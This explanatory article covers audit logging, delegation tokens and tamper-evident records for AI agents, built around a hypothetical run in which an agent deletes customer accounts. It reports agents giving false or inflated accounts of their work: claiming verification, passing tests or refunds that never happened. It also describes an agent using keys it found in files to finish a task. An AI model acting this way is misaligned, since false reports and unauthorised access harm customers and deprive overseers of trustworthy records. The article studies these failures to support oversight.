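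Cancellation is more complicated when several people share an agent. The survey describes VERA, a system that keeps a graph of who has delegated authority to whom. When one person withdraws her authority, a shared agent keeps its access as long as another independent path of authorisation remains valid. An investigator therefore needs to know which person a particular action was for, as well as whether the agent had permission.

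### Where the agent drops out of the record

A service can accept a token like Dana's, check every claim and then write only the subject to its log. RFC 8693 defines the contents of the token but does not require the service to keep them. A log format that predates agents may have a single field for the user. The service would then record "dana" in that field and omit both agents.

An investigator also can't assume that a token's subject is always the user. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a way to link records from users, agents and services. Its text makes the human user the subject of any token in a run, but its sample token has the agent as its subject and lists the user in a separate delegation chain. The paper describes the field names as placeholders, so the inconsistency may only be a drafting error. Still, a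 log that kept only the subject would identify the user under one convention and the agent under the other.

Copied keys cause a different error: the log may attribute an action to the wrong job. Many services accept a static API key, a string that works for anyone who presents it. Ordinary access tokens are usually "bearer" tokens, which work the same way until they expire. NIST warns that people often leave both kinds unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. An agent that finds a key there while looking for a way to finish its task can use it, and the service will then attribute the action to the job the key was created for.

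The Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) protocol ties a token to a private key that the caller must prove it holds, so a copied token is useless without that key. This helps less if the agent can read the key from the same disk as the token.

If the scaffold skips the second exchange and lets a sub-agent use the main agent's token, the accounts service will record the sub-agent's actions as the main agent's. With five sub-agents working at once, the service's log would not show which one took each action. Dana might still match the log entries to tool calls in the scaffold's traces by time and content, but that gets harder when several sub-agents issue similar commands.

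Even separate tokens are useful only if the identifiers in them are specific enough. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only for one task. An identifier for the agent product would show Dana only that a coding agent was involved, which she already knows. An identifier for the installation would lead her to her own machine. The run numbers in the sample token would lead her to the two traces she needs, including the one in which the main agent read the notes file. But a run ends within minutes or hours, so the run numbers are useful later only if the company keeps a record of what each one referred to.

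Records also tend to stop identifying the person and agents behind an action when work passes to another organisation. Suppose an outside company delivers the closure emails. The accounts service calls it with a key belonging to Dana's employer, so the mail company logs 412 messages from that employer, with no mention of Dana or her agents.

Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a higher-stakes case in which a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that she cannot cancel. Each company may have a log of its own part. Unless something links those logs, the user cannot show which agent caused the mistake or tell whom to ask for a refund.

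### Authenticated delegation

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that services and other outside parties should be able to verify that a caller is an AI agent, that it is acting for a specific human user, and that it has the permissions it needs for specific actions. The user creates a digital authorisation for a particular agent, and the service or agent it contacts checks that authorisation. The paper suggests that this could work much like the way people already let a calendar application read their appointments.

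Dana's sample token already identifies the user and the permissions. The proposal adds evidence that the caller is an AI agent. RFC 8693's `act` claim identifies an actor but not what kind of actor it is. In the specification's examples, the actor is sometimes an administrator's email address and sometimes a service. A reader of Dana's log can guess what "sub-agent-run-58" refers to only because somebody chose a helpful name. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing specifications have no consistent way to classify actors and proposes one. With such a label, an investigator could find every action by an agent in a given week, and a service could apply stricter rules to agents, such as a limit on bulk deletions.

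This works only for agents that identify themselves. An agent that logs in to an ordinary website with Dana's password presents no authorisation of its own, and the website may mistake it for her. NIST considers this a particular problem for consumer services, which have little or no control over how their customers' agents identify themselves. A valid authorisation is therefore good evidence that an agent acted, but when there is none, it remains unclear whether the action was taken by a person or an agent.

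The check on permissions would not have helped Dana's customers either, since the sub-agent did have permission to delete accounts.

### What NIST and the IETF are working on

RFC 8693 is a published standard, but most of the work on adapting it to agents is still in draft. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and each draft expires after six months unless renewed. The proposals from McGuinness, from Prasad and colleagues, and from Kühlewind and Birkholz are all individual drafts. IETF working groups have adopted some related documents, including one on transaction tokens, which would carry details of a request's authorisation through a chain of calls, and one on carrying identity from one organisation's systems to another's.

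Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that an agent produce a delegation record whenever it passes authority to another agent. For the test accounts, this record would list the main agent as the delegator, the sub-agent as the recipient, and account deletion as the scope, and would include an expiry time. A shared trace identifier would link it to Dana's original request and to the record of each deletion. If the accounts service logged only Dana's name and the trace identifier, she could still use the delegation record to find the sub-agent. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge in their draft that the scheme cannot deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with collusion among all the parties.

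In its February 2026 concept paper, NIST asked how to bind an agent's actions to a human authorisation and how to handle delegation. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that the agency received about 650 emailed responses, most of them with dozens of pages attached. Most respondents who commented on standards preferred to extend existing ones. NIST had initially limited the project to agents inside organisations, where an employer controls both the agents and the systems they use, but has since decided to cover consumer uses too.

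In October NIST followed with ten design principles. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them as treating each agent as an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. NIST accepts that current standards and products do not yet meet all ten. It plans a practice guide with worked implementations, but NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of NIST's cybersecurity centre, still lists the project as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for AI.)

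Companies that want separate agent identities do not have to wait for the guide. According to NIST, many technology vendors are already building registries of agents and systems to manage their credentials and delegated rights. How much these help a customer will depend partly on the customer's own settings. NIST's guidelines on protecting tokens, which it finalised in September, divide the work between cloud providers and their customers. According to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026), the provider secures the servers and signing keys and offers the security features, while the customer configures them and reviews who has access. Investigating an incident requires both to have done their part. Even if a cloud provider supported tokens that name the agent, Dana's company could still have let every agent use one shared account.

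### The privacy cost of naming people

Any record that links an agent to Dana also contains information about her. Within her company, her name adds little to what her employer can already see from her logins, but a full history of her agents' runs would show in some detail what she worked on and when.

The privacy risk is greater when the record leaves the company. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that an identifier shared along a whole delegation chain lets services link an agent's activity, and by extension its user's, across services. The chain also shows outsiders who took part earlier and roughly how the work was organised. Jones and colleagues advise putting only the necessary data in a token, which can mean identifying the user by a pseudonym or not at all.

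For the closure emails, Dana's company could send the mail company a job number that identifies no one, and keep its own record of which person and agents the number stood for. The mail company could still report a problem with that job. But its log alone wouldn't show who was behind the job, so a customer who wanted to know who had closed her account would depend on Dana's company to keep its record and disclose it. That seems a fair tradeoff for a mail company, which doesn't need to know Dana's name.

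It would work less well for the flight booking, where each company might have a reason to withhold records that show its own agent was at fault. For such cases, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the shared identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it. The companies would then have to agree on an auditor before anything went wrong. Another compromise is to use the profiles that Prasad and colleagues propose, which range from disclosing the whole chain to disclosing only the current actor.

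### Why names do not explain the deletions

If the accounts service had logged the full token with every deletion, the 412 entries would differ only in the account and the time. They would not show which 37 accounts belonged to customers and which 375 were test accounts.

The entries would lead Dana to the sub-agent, which may have done exactly what the main agent asked. The main agent could have taken its rule for recognising test accounts from the notes file. No token identifies the file's author, because the author delegated nothing. Booth and colleagues list tracking prompts and input data among the project's areas of interest, and such tracking could add the file to the history. That record would show that the main agent had read the file, but not why it chose those accounts.

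## What an audit log must capture, and how to show it is complete

The names in a token fill only a few fields of a log entry. To find the 37 customers among 412 deleted accounts, Dana needs entries that describe each account as it was before the deletion. She also needs evidence that nobody has altered the entries and that none are missing.

In an audit log, software other than the model records events for later examination. Chan and colleagues made an early case for such records in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), which discusses three ways to make agents' activity visible: identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Each has more and less revealing versions, and the paper considers how much the more revealing ones reduce privacy.

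### One deletion in five layers

Suppose the sub-agent deletes the accounts by running a script that logs in to the database with Dana's credential and sends one delete command. The company's account system then detects the closed accounts and triggers a closure email for each. At least five layers of software can record this. One is a gateway, a server that some companies place between their agents and other systems to check and forward requests.

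| Layer | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model messages | Dana's request, the text of the notes file, the sub-agent's instructions, the final report | Whether the reported actions happened |
| Scaffold | Each tool call, with its arguments, result and time | What a script did after it started |
| Gateway | Each request that passes through it, with its credential and destination | Requests that take another route |
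| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, network connections | The meaning of a command to the database |
| Database | The command, the login and the rows that changed | Dana's request, the notes file and the agents |

Only the model messages contain both the phrase "test accounts" and the email domain that the agent took to define it, so they are the best place to look for where the agent turned a vague category into a rule. But they consist of text that the models received or produced, so the words "verified the result" in a message are weak evidence that the sub-agent did so.

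The scaffold executes the tool calls, so its log does not depend on the model's account of them. Its entry for the deletion may still contain only the name of a script and the output "412 removed". An earlier tool call contains the script's text if the agent wrote it during the run. If the script was already on the disk, the log may not include its text, and a colleague could edit the file before Dana reads it.

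A gateway that handles only web requests would miss the deletion, because the script connects to the database directly. The operating system could record that connection and the time a program opened the notes file. It would not normally record the delete command, because the connection is encrypted.

The database makes the changes itself, so it can record every row that changed, although many databases do this only after an administrator turns it on. Its record would list all 412 deleted accounts and Dana's login, but not the reason for the deletions.

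### How a shared identifier joins the records

Programs can connect the layers by attaching the same trace identifier to every record of a run. Kühlewind and Birkholz add a parent identifier, which points to the event that led to the current one. Dana could follow these pointers from a customer's missing account to the tool call that ran the script, then to the main agent's delegation, and finally to her own request.

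She might not come across the notes file by following the pointers, because they record only which event started which. The main agent's reading of the file is in the same trace, but it did not start the sub-agent or the script, so it may not be the parent of any event.

The latest version of the draft, from September 2026, proposes four types of record that share the trace identifier. Besides the delegation record, it proposes interaction records for prompts, approvals and refusals, action records for operations on other systems, and authorization transition records for changes in permission, such as an approval that lets an agent write to a calendar it could previously only read. An auditor could replay the authorization transition records to find what an agent was allowed to do at any moment. If Dana had approved the deletion, for example, these records could show whether she did so before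 or after it began.

No central system matches the records. The scheme works only if every program passes the identifiers on, and a program can easily drop them. A web request can carry them in a header, but Dana's script would have to put them somewhere the database will record them, such as a comment in the delete command. Otherwise she would have to match entries by time, which is unreliable when several agents are working at once and the servers' clocks disagree by a second or two.

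The proposal has no official standing so far. The first version, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, appeared in May 2026, and the September version removed "AI" from the title. In between, the IETF declined Kühlewind's request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), for a session on the subject. Supporters had hoped to form a working group.

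### What logging software leaves out by default

Many companies already collect records from their programs with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common names and formats for such records. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a span for each call to an agent, with fields for the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, and the model that produced the response. Dana could tell from the model field that a developer had replaced the model since her previous run.

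OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a separate span for tool calls. It requires every such span to record the type of operation and recommends recording the tool's name. The arguments and the result are optional, and the document warns that both may contain sensitive information. Software that follows the conventions should also leave out messages to and from the model unless someone chooses to record them.

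With these defaults, Dana's log would show that a sub-agent ran a tool at 10:12, how long it took and that it ended without an error. It would not contain the delete command, the text of the notes file or the number of accounts.

An operator can instead store the messages in the spans, which the document describes as suitable for test systems, or store them separately and put only a reference in the span. The document recommends separate storage for live systems with sensitive data or large volumes. The operator has to set up either option before the run, because messages that weren't stored can't be recovered afterward.

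Sampling can cause further gaps. Companies often keep only a fraction of their spans, which is enough to find out why a website is slow, but an audit log must record every deletion. Under the conventions, software that uploads messages to separate storage should do so even for spans left out of the sample, which partly addresses the problem.

The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions*, a guide from the software vendor TrueFoundry, calls them an emerging vocabulary and advises companies to track versions. Existing software should keep using the older field names until a user opts in to the newer ones, so one company's programs may record the same thing under two names.

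### Requests and effects

Even with every optional field turned on, a scaffold's log is mainly a log of requests. Dana's might contain this command:

```
DELETE FROM accounts
WHERE email LIKE '%@mailbox.example'
  AND created < '2026-03-01';
```

The command contains a rule for choosing accounts, not a list of them. If Dana searches the database with the same rule afterwards, she will find nothing, because the accounts are gone. A search of last night's backup may give a slightly different list, since people could have closed accounts or changed their addresses between the backup and the command.

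A request can also fail, or it can time out after the database has carried it out, in which case the scaffold's log shows an error for a deletion that succeeded. A request can also have effects that don't appear in its text. The command above contains no reference to emails, yet it caused 412 to be sent, and the only evidence of them is in the records of the account system and the mail company.

Kühlewind and Birkholz want software to create action records at the point where an action takes effect, so that they reflect the request the service received rather than the agent's description of it. Their sample record describes a request, naming a calendar service and the operation "create_event", but has no field for the resulting event. They leave outcomes to a separate record that the service produces.

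### A minimal event record

For actions that change data, a log can close this gap by recording the state before and after each change. If the company also uses tokens that identify agents, the entry for one customer's account could contain the following:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Event | `del-219` | Distinguishes this deletion from the other 411 |
| Trace | `trace-7c1` | Links the entry to the rest of the run |
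| Parent | `call-17` | Identifies the tool call that caused the deletion |
| Time | 14 April 2026, 10:12:07 UTC | Places the event in order |
| Actor | `sub-agent-run-58` | Identifies the agent that acted |
| On behalf of | `dana` | Identifies the person whose authority it used |
| Authority | `accounts.delete`, until 10:30 | Gives the permission in force at the time |
| Request | The full delete command | Preserves the rule that selected the account |
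| Target | Account 20418 | Identifies the record that changed |
| State before | Address at mailbox.example, created 9 January, last payment 2 April | Shows what the deletion removed |
| State after | No such account | Shows the effect |
| Result | Success | Separates completed actions from failed ones |
| Recorder | `accounts-database` | Identifies the software that wrote the entry |
| Previous hash | `9f3c…` | Helps reveal later changes to the log |

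With the earlier state in each entry, Dana can search the 412 entries for accounts with a recent payment and quickly find most of the 37 customers. She could not have done that from the token or the delete command. It also matters which system writes the entry, because an entry from the database that deleted the row is better evidence of the deletion than one from a scaffold that received the message "412 removed".

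Shi and DiFranzo would add the policy that applied, along with any check or referral to a person. In Dana's run those last fields would be empty, from which an investigator could tell that nobody had reviewed the list. Kühlewind and Birkholz also treat missing evidence as a fact worth recording.

### Revealing changed entries with a hash chain

An ordinary log file is easy to edit, but a hash chain makes edits visible. It relies on a hash function *H*, which turns data of any length into a short value. With a good hash function, changing even one letter of the data produces a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same value.

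The software that writes the log calculates a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is entry number *i*, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every entry up to that point.

In a toy version that can be checked by hand, each entry is a single number. The hash starts at 0, and each new hash is the last three digits of the previous hash times 31 plus the entry. Dana's log has three entries: the agents listed 412 accounts, deleted 412 and caused 412 emails. Somebody later changes the second entry to 375 to hide the deletion of the customers' accounts.

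| Entry | Original log | Original hash | Altered log | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accounts listed | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| 2. Accounts deleted | 412 | 184 | **375** | **147** |
| 3. Emails sent | 412 | 116 | 412 | **969** |

For the original second entry, 31 × 412 + 412 = 13,184, which gives 184. After the change, the sum is 13,147, which gives 147. The third entry's hash changes too, although nobody edited that entry. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find that the results don't match the stored hashes.

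The toy function has only 1,000 possible results, so a forger could quickly find a false entry that gives the matching one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has 2²⁵⁶ possible results.

A better hash function does not help if the forger can rewrite the whole log. He could replace the stored hashes with 147 and 969, and the altered chain would pass every check. He could also remove the third entry and leave a valid chain of two. Dana can detect either change only if someone has kept the original final hash, 116, where the forger cannot change it.

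The danger is greatest when an agent's own credential can write to the log. If the log is a table in the customer database and Dana's login administers that database, the sub-agent can change the log as easily as the accounts. Even an agent that isn't trying to hide anything might delete old logs if it is told to free disk space. Allowing an agent only to add entries is safer, but it can still add false ones.

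Kühlewind and Birkholz similarly argue that records kept by the agents themselves may be useful but cannot prove to an outsider what happened. Their draft therefore has a separate auditing service sign records with its own key. The draft also allows agents to store their own records and exchange them over their existing connections, which is simpler but requires more trust in whoever runs the agents.

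### Merkle trees and outside witnesses

To check an entry in a chain against the final hash, a person needs every later entry as well. That is slow for a long log and awkward for a private one. A Merkle tree arranges the hashes so that a few are enough. For four entries *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the software first hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and finally combines the pairs into a single value called the root:

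root = *H*( *H*(*H*(*a*) ‖ *H*(*b*)) ‖ *H*(*H*(*c*) ‖ *H*(*d*)) )

To prove that *c* is in the log, the company provides *c*, the hash of *d* and the combined hash of *a* and *b*. The person checking recalculates the root from these and compares it with a copy from a trusted source. The number of extra hashes grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, so 412 entries require at most 9 and a million require 20. A customer could confirm that the entry about her account was in the log without seeing anybody else's. The same structure allows a short proof that today's log begins with everything in yesterday's.

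The trusted copy of the root has to come from outside the company. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest registering records with a transparency log, an append-only log that returns a signed receipt. Once the log has issued a receipt, the company cannot plausibly deny that the record existed or claim that it had different contents. If one log is not enough, their draft suggests registering records with several and checking that the logs' histories agree.

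A receipt does not show that a record is true. If a scaffold incorrectly reports 375 deletions, the transparency log will preserve the error. The draft offers a partial answer in attestation, which is evidence of what software was running, and in what configuration, when it created the record. Attestation could show that somebody had modified the scaffold, but an unmodified scaffold may still report the wrong number because of a bug.

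A company that sends its root to a witness once an hour leaves up to an hour's entries open to undetected changes. Under the draft, companies should register records of consequential actions before those records leave their systems, or as soon as the network allows.

### Events that nobody recorded

No arrangement of hashes can reveal an event that was never logged. If the toy log had no entry for the deletion, it would consist of two entries with the hashes 412 and 184, and both hashes would be correct. A Merkle tree over the same two entries would also pass every check.

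To look for missing entries, Dana has to compare the log with something else. One option is to count, as an accountant would. If no entries are missing,

accounts before + accounts created − accounts deleted = accounts after.

If the database held 18,230 accounts before the run and the log records 3 additions and 412 deletions, it should now hold 17,821. If it holds 17,820, one change is missing from the log.

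Operators can also check the five layers' records against each other. If the operating system recorded a connection to the database but the gateway recorded no request, the script went around the gateway. If the mail company sent 412 closure emails and the database logged only 375 deletions, one of those records is incomplete. The comparison is more convincing when different people control the records, since a single administrator could remove the same event from both.

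Programs can make omissions easier to find by writing one entry before an action and another after it. A crash during the action would then leave a first entry with no matching result. The database could also refuse to delete anything when it cannot write the first entry, but a full log disk would then stop legitimate work. Regular entries during quiet periods let an investigator distinguish an idle hour from one when logging failed.

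These methods give partial assurance. The count would balance if an agent deleted one account and created another without logging either. It would also miss anything the agent only read. If the sub-agent had copied the customers' addresses into a file, the number of accounts would have stayed the same, and Dana would have needed a record of what it read to find out.

### What public documents say about records

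It is hard for outsiders to tell how many agent systems keep adequate records. The 63 public documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, 46 of them research papers, give some indication. Besides tools, traces and recovery, the study rated how clearly each document described the limits of an agent's authority, privacy and ways to dispute an action:

| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
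| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Limits of the agent's authority | 17 | 38 | 8 | 0 |
| Privacy and surveillance | 9 | 38 | 16 | 0 |
| A way to dispute an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

Many of the ratings were "partial". A document might say, for example, that an agent has limited permissions without explaining how a request in ordinary language maps onto them. None of the research papers clearly described a way to dispute an action, and the only clear description came from general work on contestable AI rather than from a system that runs agents. A keyword search of the same material showed a similar pattern. Terms related to tools and traces had an average hit rate of 0.49, compared with 0.11 for terms such as rollback, independent validation and appeal.

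The kind of document explains part of the difference. A research paper has to explain an agent's tools in order to report its results, whereas a company may describe its complaints procedure in its terms of service.

Shi and DiFranzo argue that a trace becomes evidence for accountability only when it connects an action to somebody who can review and correct it. A customer whose account Dana's agent deleted cannot see the trace and has no way to refer to the event. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving people affected by an action an identifier for it, which the company could include in the closure email. The company could then produce different views of the same record. A developer might need the full run, and an auditor might need the permissions and software versions. The customer would need to know only what was done to her account, the reason given for it, which organisation is responsible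 and how to seek correction.

### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 delay* (2026), the logs must cover risks and modifications, monitoring after the system goes on the market, and monitoring of its operation. The logs must be kept for at least six months.

These duties do not apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from 2 August. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as medical devices and machinery.

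Stand-alone high-risk systems include those for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Deleting test accounts does not obviously fit any of these, so the Act would probably not require a log of Dana's run even after 2027. If the same company used an agent to sort job applications, the Act would probably require a log.

Other laws may apply to particular actions. Kühlewind and Birkholz mention SOX, a US law on corporate accounts, and PSD2, the EU's payments directive, which require companies to be able to attribute and audit transactions. They note that a conventional log may show only that a payment was made, without the request or approval behind it.

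Six months may also be too short, because a customer who uses her account once a year could discover the deletion after the company had legitimately discarded the log. Shi and DiFranzo recommend setting retention periods by type of action and preserving the relevant records when a dispute begins. Dana's company could, for example, keep entries for account deletions longer than entries for routine searches.

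### Cost, privacy and secrets in logs

The entries about the 412 accounts would take up little space. The model messages could take up far more, because a scaffold normally sends the model the whole conversation again at each step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the log stores the full input every time, a run of *n* steps produces

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 500 × *n*(*n* + 1) tokens.

If the log stores the whole conversation again at each step, a 22-step run takes up 253,000 tokens, although the conversation contains only 22,000. A 200-step run takes up about 20 million instead of 200,000. Storing each message once and referring to it afterwards avoids most of this repetition. The log then also needs to record when the scaffold shortened or replaced earlier messages, so that an investigator can tell what text the model had at a particular step.

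Privacy is harder to manage. The logged earlier state of each account is a second copy of customer data, which fewer people may think to protect. Messages can contain anything that Dana typed or the agent read. Tool calls can also contain secrets. If an agent runs a command that lists a program's settings, the result may include passwords and access keys, which anyone who can read the log can then use. Google's guidance on securing agents accordingly treats logs as a possible target for attackers.

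Companies can remove sensitive text from a log before storing it, but they may also remove evidence. In Dana's case, a filter that blanked out email addresses would hide the domain that explains why the agent selected the accounts. Replacing only the part before the @ sign would protect most of the personal information and keep the domain visible.

Another approach is to put only a hash in the shared log and keep the content elsewhere under stricter control, as Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend. The company can later delete a customer's data without breaking the chain, although the remaining entry proves only that some record once existed. Anyone can try to guess a short value, such as an email address, by hashing likely candidates and looking for a match, so the software should add a random secret to it before hashing. Even then, registering the hash reveals that something happened at a particular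 time.

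## How much an agent's own report tells

Before Dana opened any logs, she had only the agent's own report of the run: "I listed the matching accounts, removed 412 test accounts and verified the result."

The model that chooses an agent's actions also writes the report on them, and it can write "verified" whether or not it checked anything. The mode display that MD-88 pilots relied on was different because a fixed rule connected it to the state of the autopilot.

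The scaffold's log does not depend on the model's account, so researchers can measure a self-report against it.

### Comparing plans, logs and reports

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, made this comparison for SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers recorded while working on their own projects. It contains 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls, and about 83% of the sessions used Claude Code. For each session, the researchers looked for the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls and its final message to the developer.

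To compare the plans and reports with the tool calls, they reduced all three to sequences of six action types: reading, writing, executing, using the network, orchestrating (managing task lists and sub-agents) and other. A program classified the tool calls by tool name and command. For the plans and reports, a language model first extracted each step and claim, and a program then classified them by their wording.

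The study uses four measures. In the formulas, *P* is the plan, *L* the log and *R* the report, and |*L*| is the number of actions in the log.

Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

Om = 1 − (actions in *L* that a claim in *R* refers to) / |*L*|

Recoverability measures how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. A model that sees only the report lists the types of action it implies, and a program counts how many of these match the log, type by type. The score, known as F1, is

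F1 = 2 × matches / (actions listed + actions in the log).

Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of action types that appears in both records in the same order, with gaps allowed:

Div = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|

The repair index compares the report with the other two records. It is positive when the report fits the plan better than the log:

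Rep = LCS(*R*, *P*) / |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) / |*R*|

Suppose an agent has to fix a login page:

| Record | Content | Action types |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Read the code, edit it, run the tests | Read, write, execute |
| Log | Two files read, two files edited | Read, read, write, write |
| Report | "I edited the code and ran the tests." | Write, execute |

The claim about editing refers to one of the four calls, so omission is 0.75. A reader of the report would list one write and one execute, but only the write matches, so recoverability is 2 × 1 / (2 + 4) = 0.33. The log contains two of the three planned steps in order, so divergence is 0.33. The whole report fits the plan but only half of it fits the log, so the repair index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

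### What the reports left out

Mean omission was 0.906 across 5,115 sessions, so reports covered about one action in eleven on average. Mean recoverability was 0.202 across 5,289 sessions.

Much of this follows from how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The study matched each claim to at most one action, so a claim such as "I updated all twelve configuration files" would count as a reference to one action, although it describes twelve. A report with four claims about 59 actions therefore has an omission of at least 0.93, even if every claim is true and important. If a reader correctly listed four of the 59 actions, recoverability would be only 0.13.

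Dana's report mentions two of the run's 22 tool calls: the query that listed the accounts and the command that deleted them. Omission is therefore 1 − 2/22 = 0.91, almost exactly the average. The words "verified the result" match no call, because no logged call checked the accounts after the deletion.

That false claim raises recoverability and does not lower the other measure. A reader would infer three commands from the report: a query, a deletion and a check. If at least three of the 22 calls ran commands, all three count as matches, and recoverability is 2 × 3 / (3 + 22) = 0.24. Without the claim of verification, it would be 0.17.

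Omission also gives every action equal weight. A good summary leaves most actions out, since describing all 22 calls would make it nearly as long as the log. Suppose the agent had instead written: "I deleted 412 accounts with addresses at mailbox.example, which a notes file lists as a test domain. I did not check whether customers use it." This report also refers to two calls, the deletion and the reading of the notes file, so its omission is again 0.91. But Dana would have learned from it what rule the agent used, where the rule came from and what to check next.

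In the real sessions, omission was a poor warning sign. The omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude that thin reports are normal and do not indicate that a session went wrong.

### Reports that resemble abandoned plans

The agents often departed from their plans. In the 2,646 sessions with a recoverable plan, mean divergence was 0.357, and the agents skipped about 28% of the planned steps. Departing from the plan had no measurable connection with whether developers later changed the code, which makes sense if agents drop steps for good reasons as they learn more about a task.

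Across the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the median repair index was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the index rose with the divergence between plan and log (a rank correlation of 0.55). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich interpret this to mean that the further an agent departs from its plan, the more its report drifts back toward that plan.

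The definitions themselves account for part of this pattern. When divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order. Anything the report has in common with the plan, it then also has in common with the log, so the repair index cannot be positive. More generally,

Rep ≤ Div × |*P*| / |*R*|,

so the index has more room to be positive as divergence grows. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three sequences and found nearly the same relationship, but this does not remove the dependence. They could measure its size by shuffling reports between sessions and seeing how much of the correlation remains.

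The six action types are also coarse. If Dana's agent had planned a query, a deletion and a check, any three commands would have counted as following the plan, with a divergence of zero. The drift toward the plan is plausible, though the study doesn't establish how strong it is. An operator has good reason to compare a report with the plan when a planned step seems missing from the log.

### Claims that the log does not support

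About a third of the claims in the reports concerned outcomes, such as a fixed bug, and most of the others described actions. The researchers checked 99 claims by hand against the logs. One agent reported "All tests pass", but it had only searched the text of the test files and had not run any tests. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the remote repository, but the log contained no push. A third agent claimed to have created a pull request (a proposal to merge code) when it had only inspected existing work. Other claims were accurate, including one agent's report that it had posted a review comment.

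A language model had judged the same 99 claims. It found support for 66 of them, whereas the person found support for 36. They agreed on 55 claims, or 55.6%. Given how often each of them answered "supported", chance alone would have produced agreement on 45.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model's verdict was more favourable to the agent. The model judged 35.3% of claims in the whole collection unsupported, but the researchers drew no conclusion from that figure because agreement was so poor. If the model was equally lenient throughout, the true share is higher.

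*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides a better measurement from the same collection. One researcher compared 435 reports with the records of the preceding work, and another verified the judgements. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they established. The researchers do not present this as an estimate for all of SWE-chat, partly because the records were too incomplete to settle some claims.

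They also analysed 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, though the work itself was often real. One agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the health result was for an older version of the software. Another reported "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output down to a line that showed only that the check had run. Users needed a median of three further messages to sort out such a problem.

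*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Of the 16,118 episodes found, 22.58% involved an inaccurate self-report by the agent. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of episodes per user message fell.

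The method detects a false report only when the developer objects, so it misses any that the developer believed. Dana's session would not have counted until she complained to the agent. A resolution was visible in 9.33% of the episodes, and in 91.49% of those the agent corrected the problem only after the developer pushed back.

These three results are not independent. More than a quarter of the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied come from SWE-chat, and Yang and colleagues drew their withdrawn claims from problems that the earlier study had identified. The developers in SWE-chat also chose to publish their sessions, so sessions from private company projects may differ.

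### False claims of completion outside coding

Agents make false claims of completion in other kinds of work too. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, using a program's check of the final state of the database for each one. In one, an airline agent told a customer that it had changed her reservation and refunded $686, but the database contained no such change.

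Of the failed conversations, 45% in the airline tests and about 47% in the retail tests ended with a false claim of success. The figure was 3% in the telecom tests, where the simulated customer could also check and change the state of the system. The ability to check may have discouraged false claims, but Advani treats this only as a hypothesis, because the telecom tests differed in other ways and were the only ones of their kind. About 6% of all conversations, including successful ones, ended with a false claim of success.

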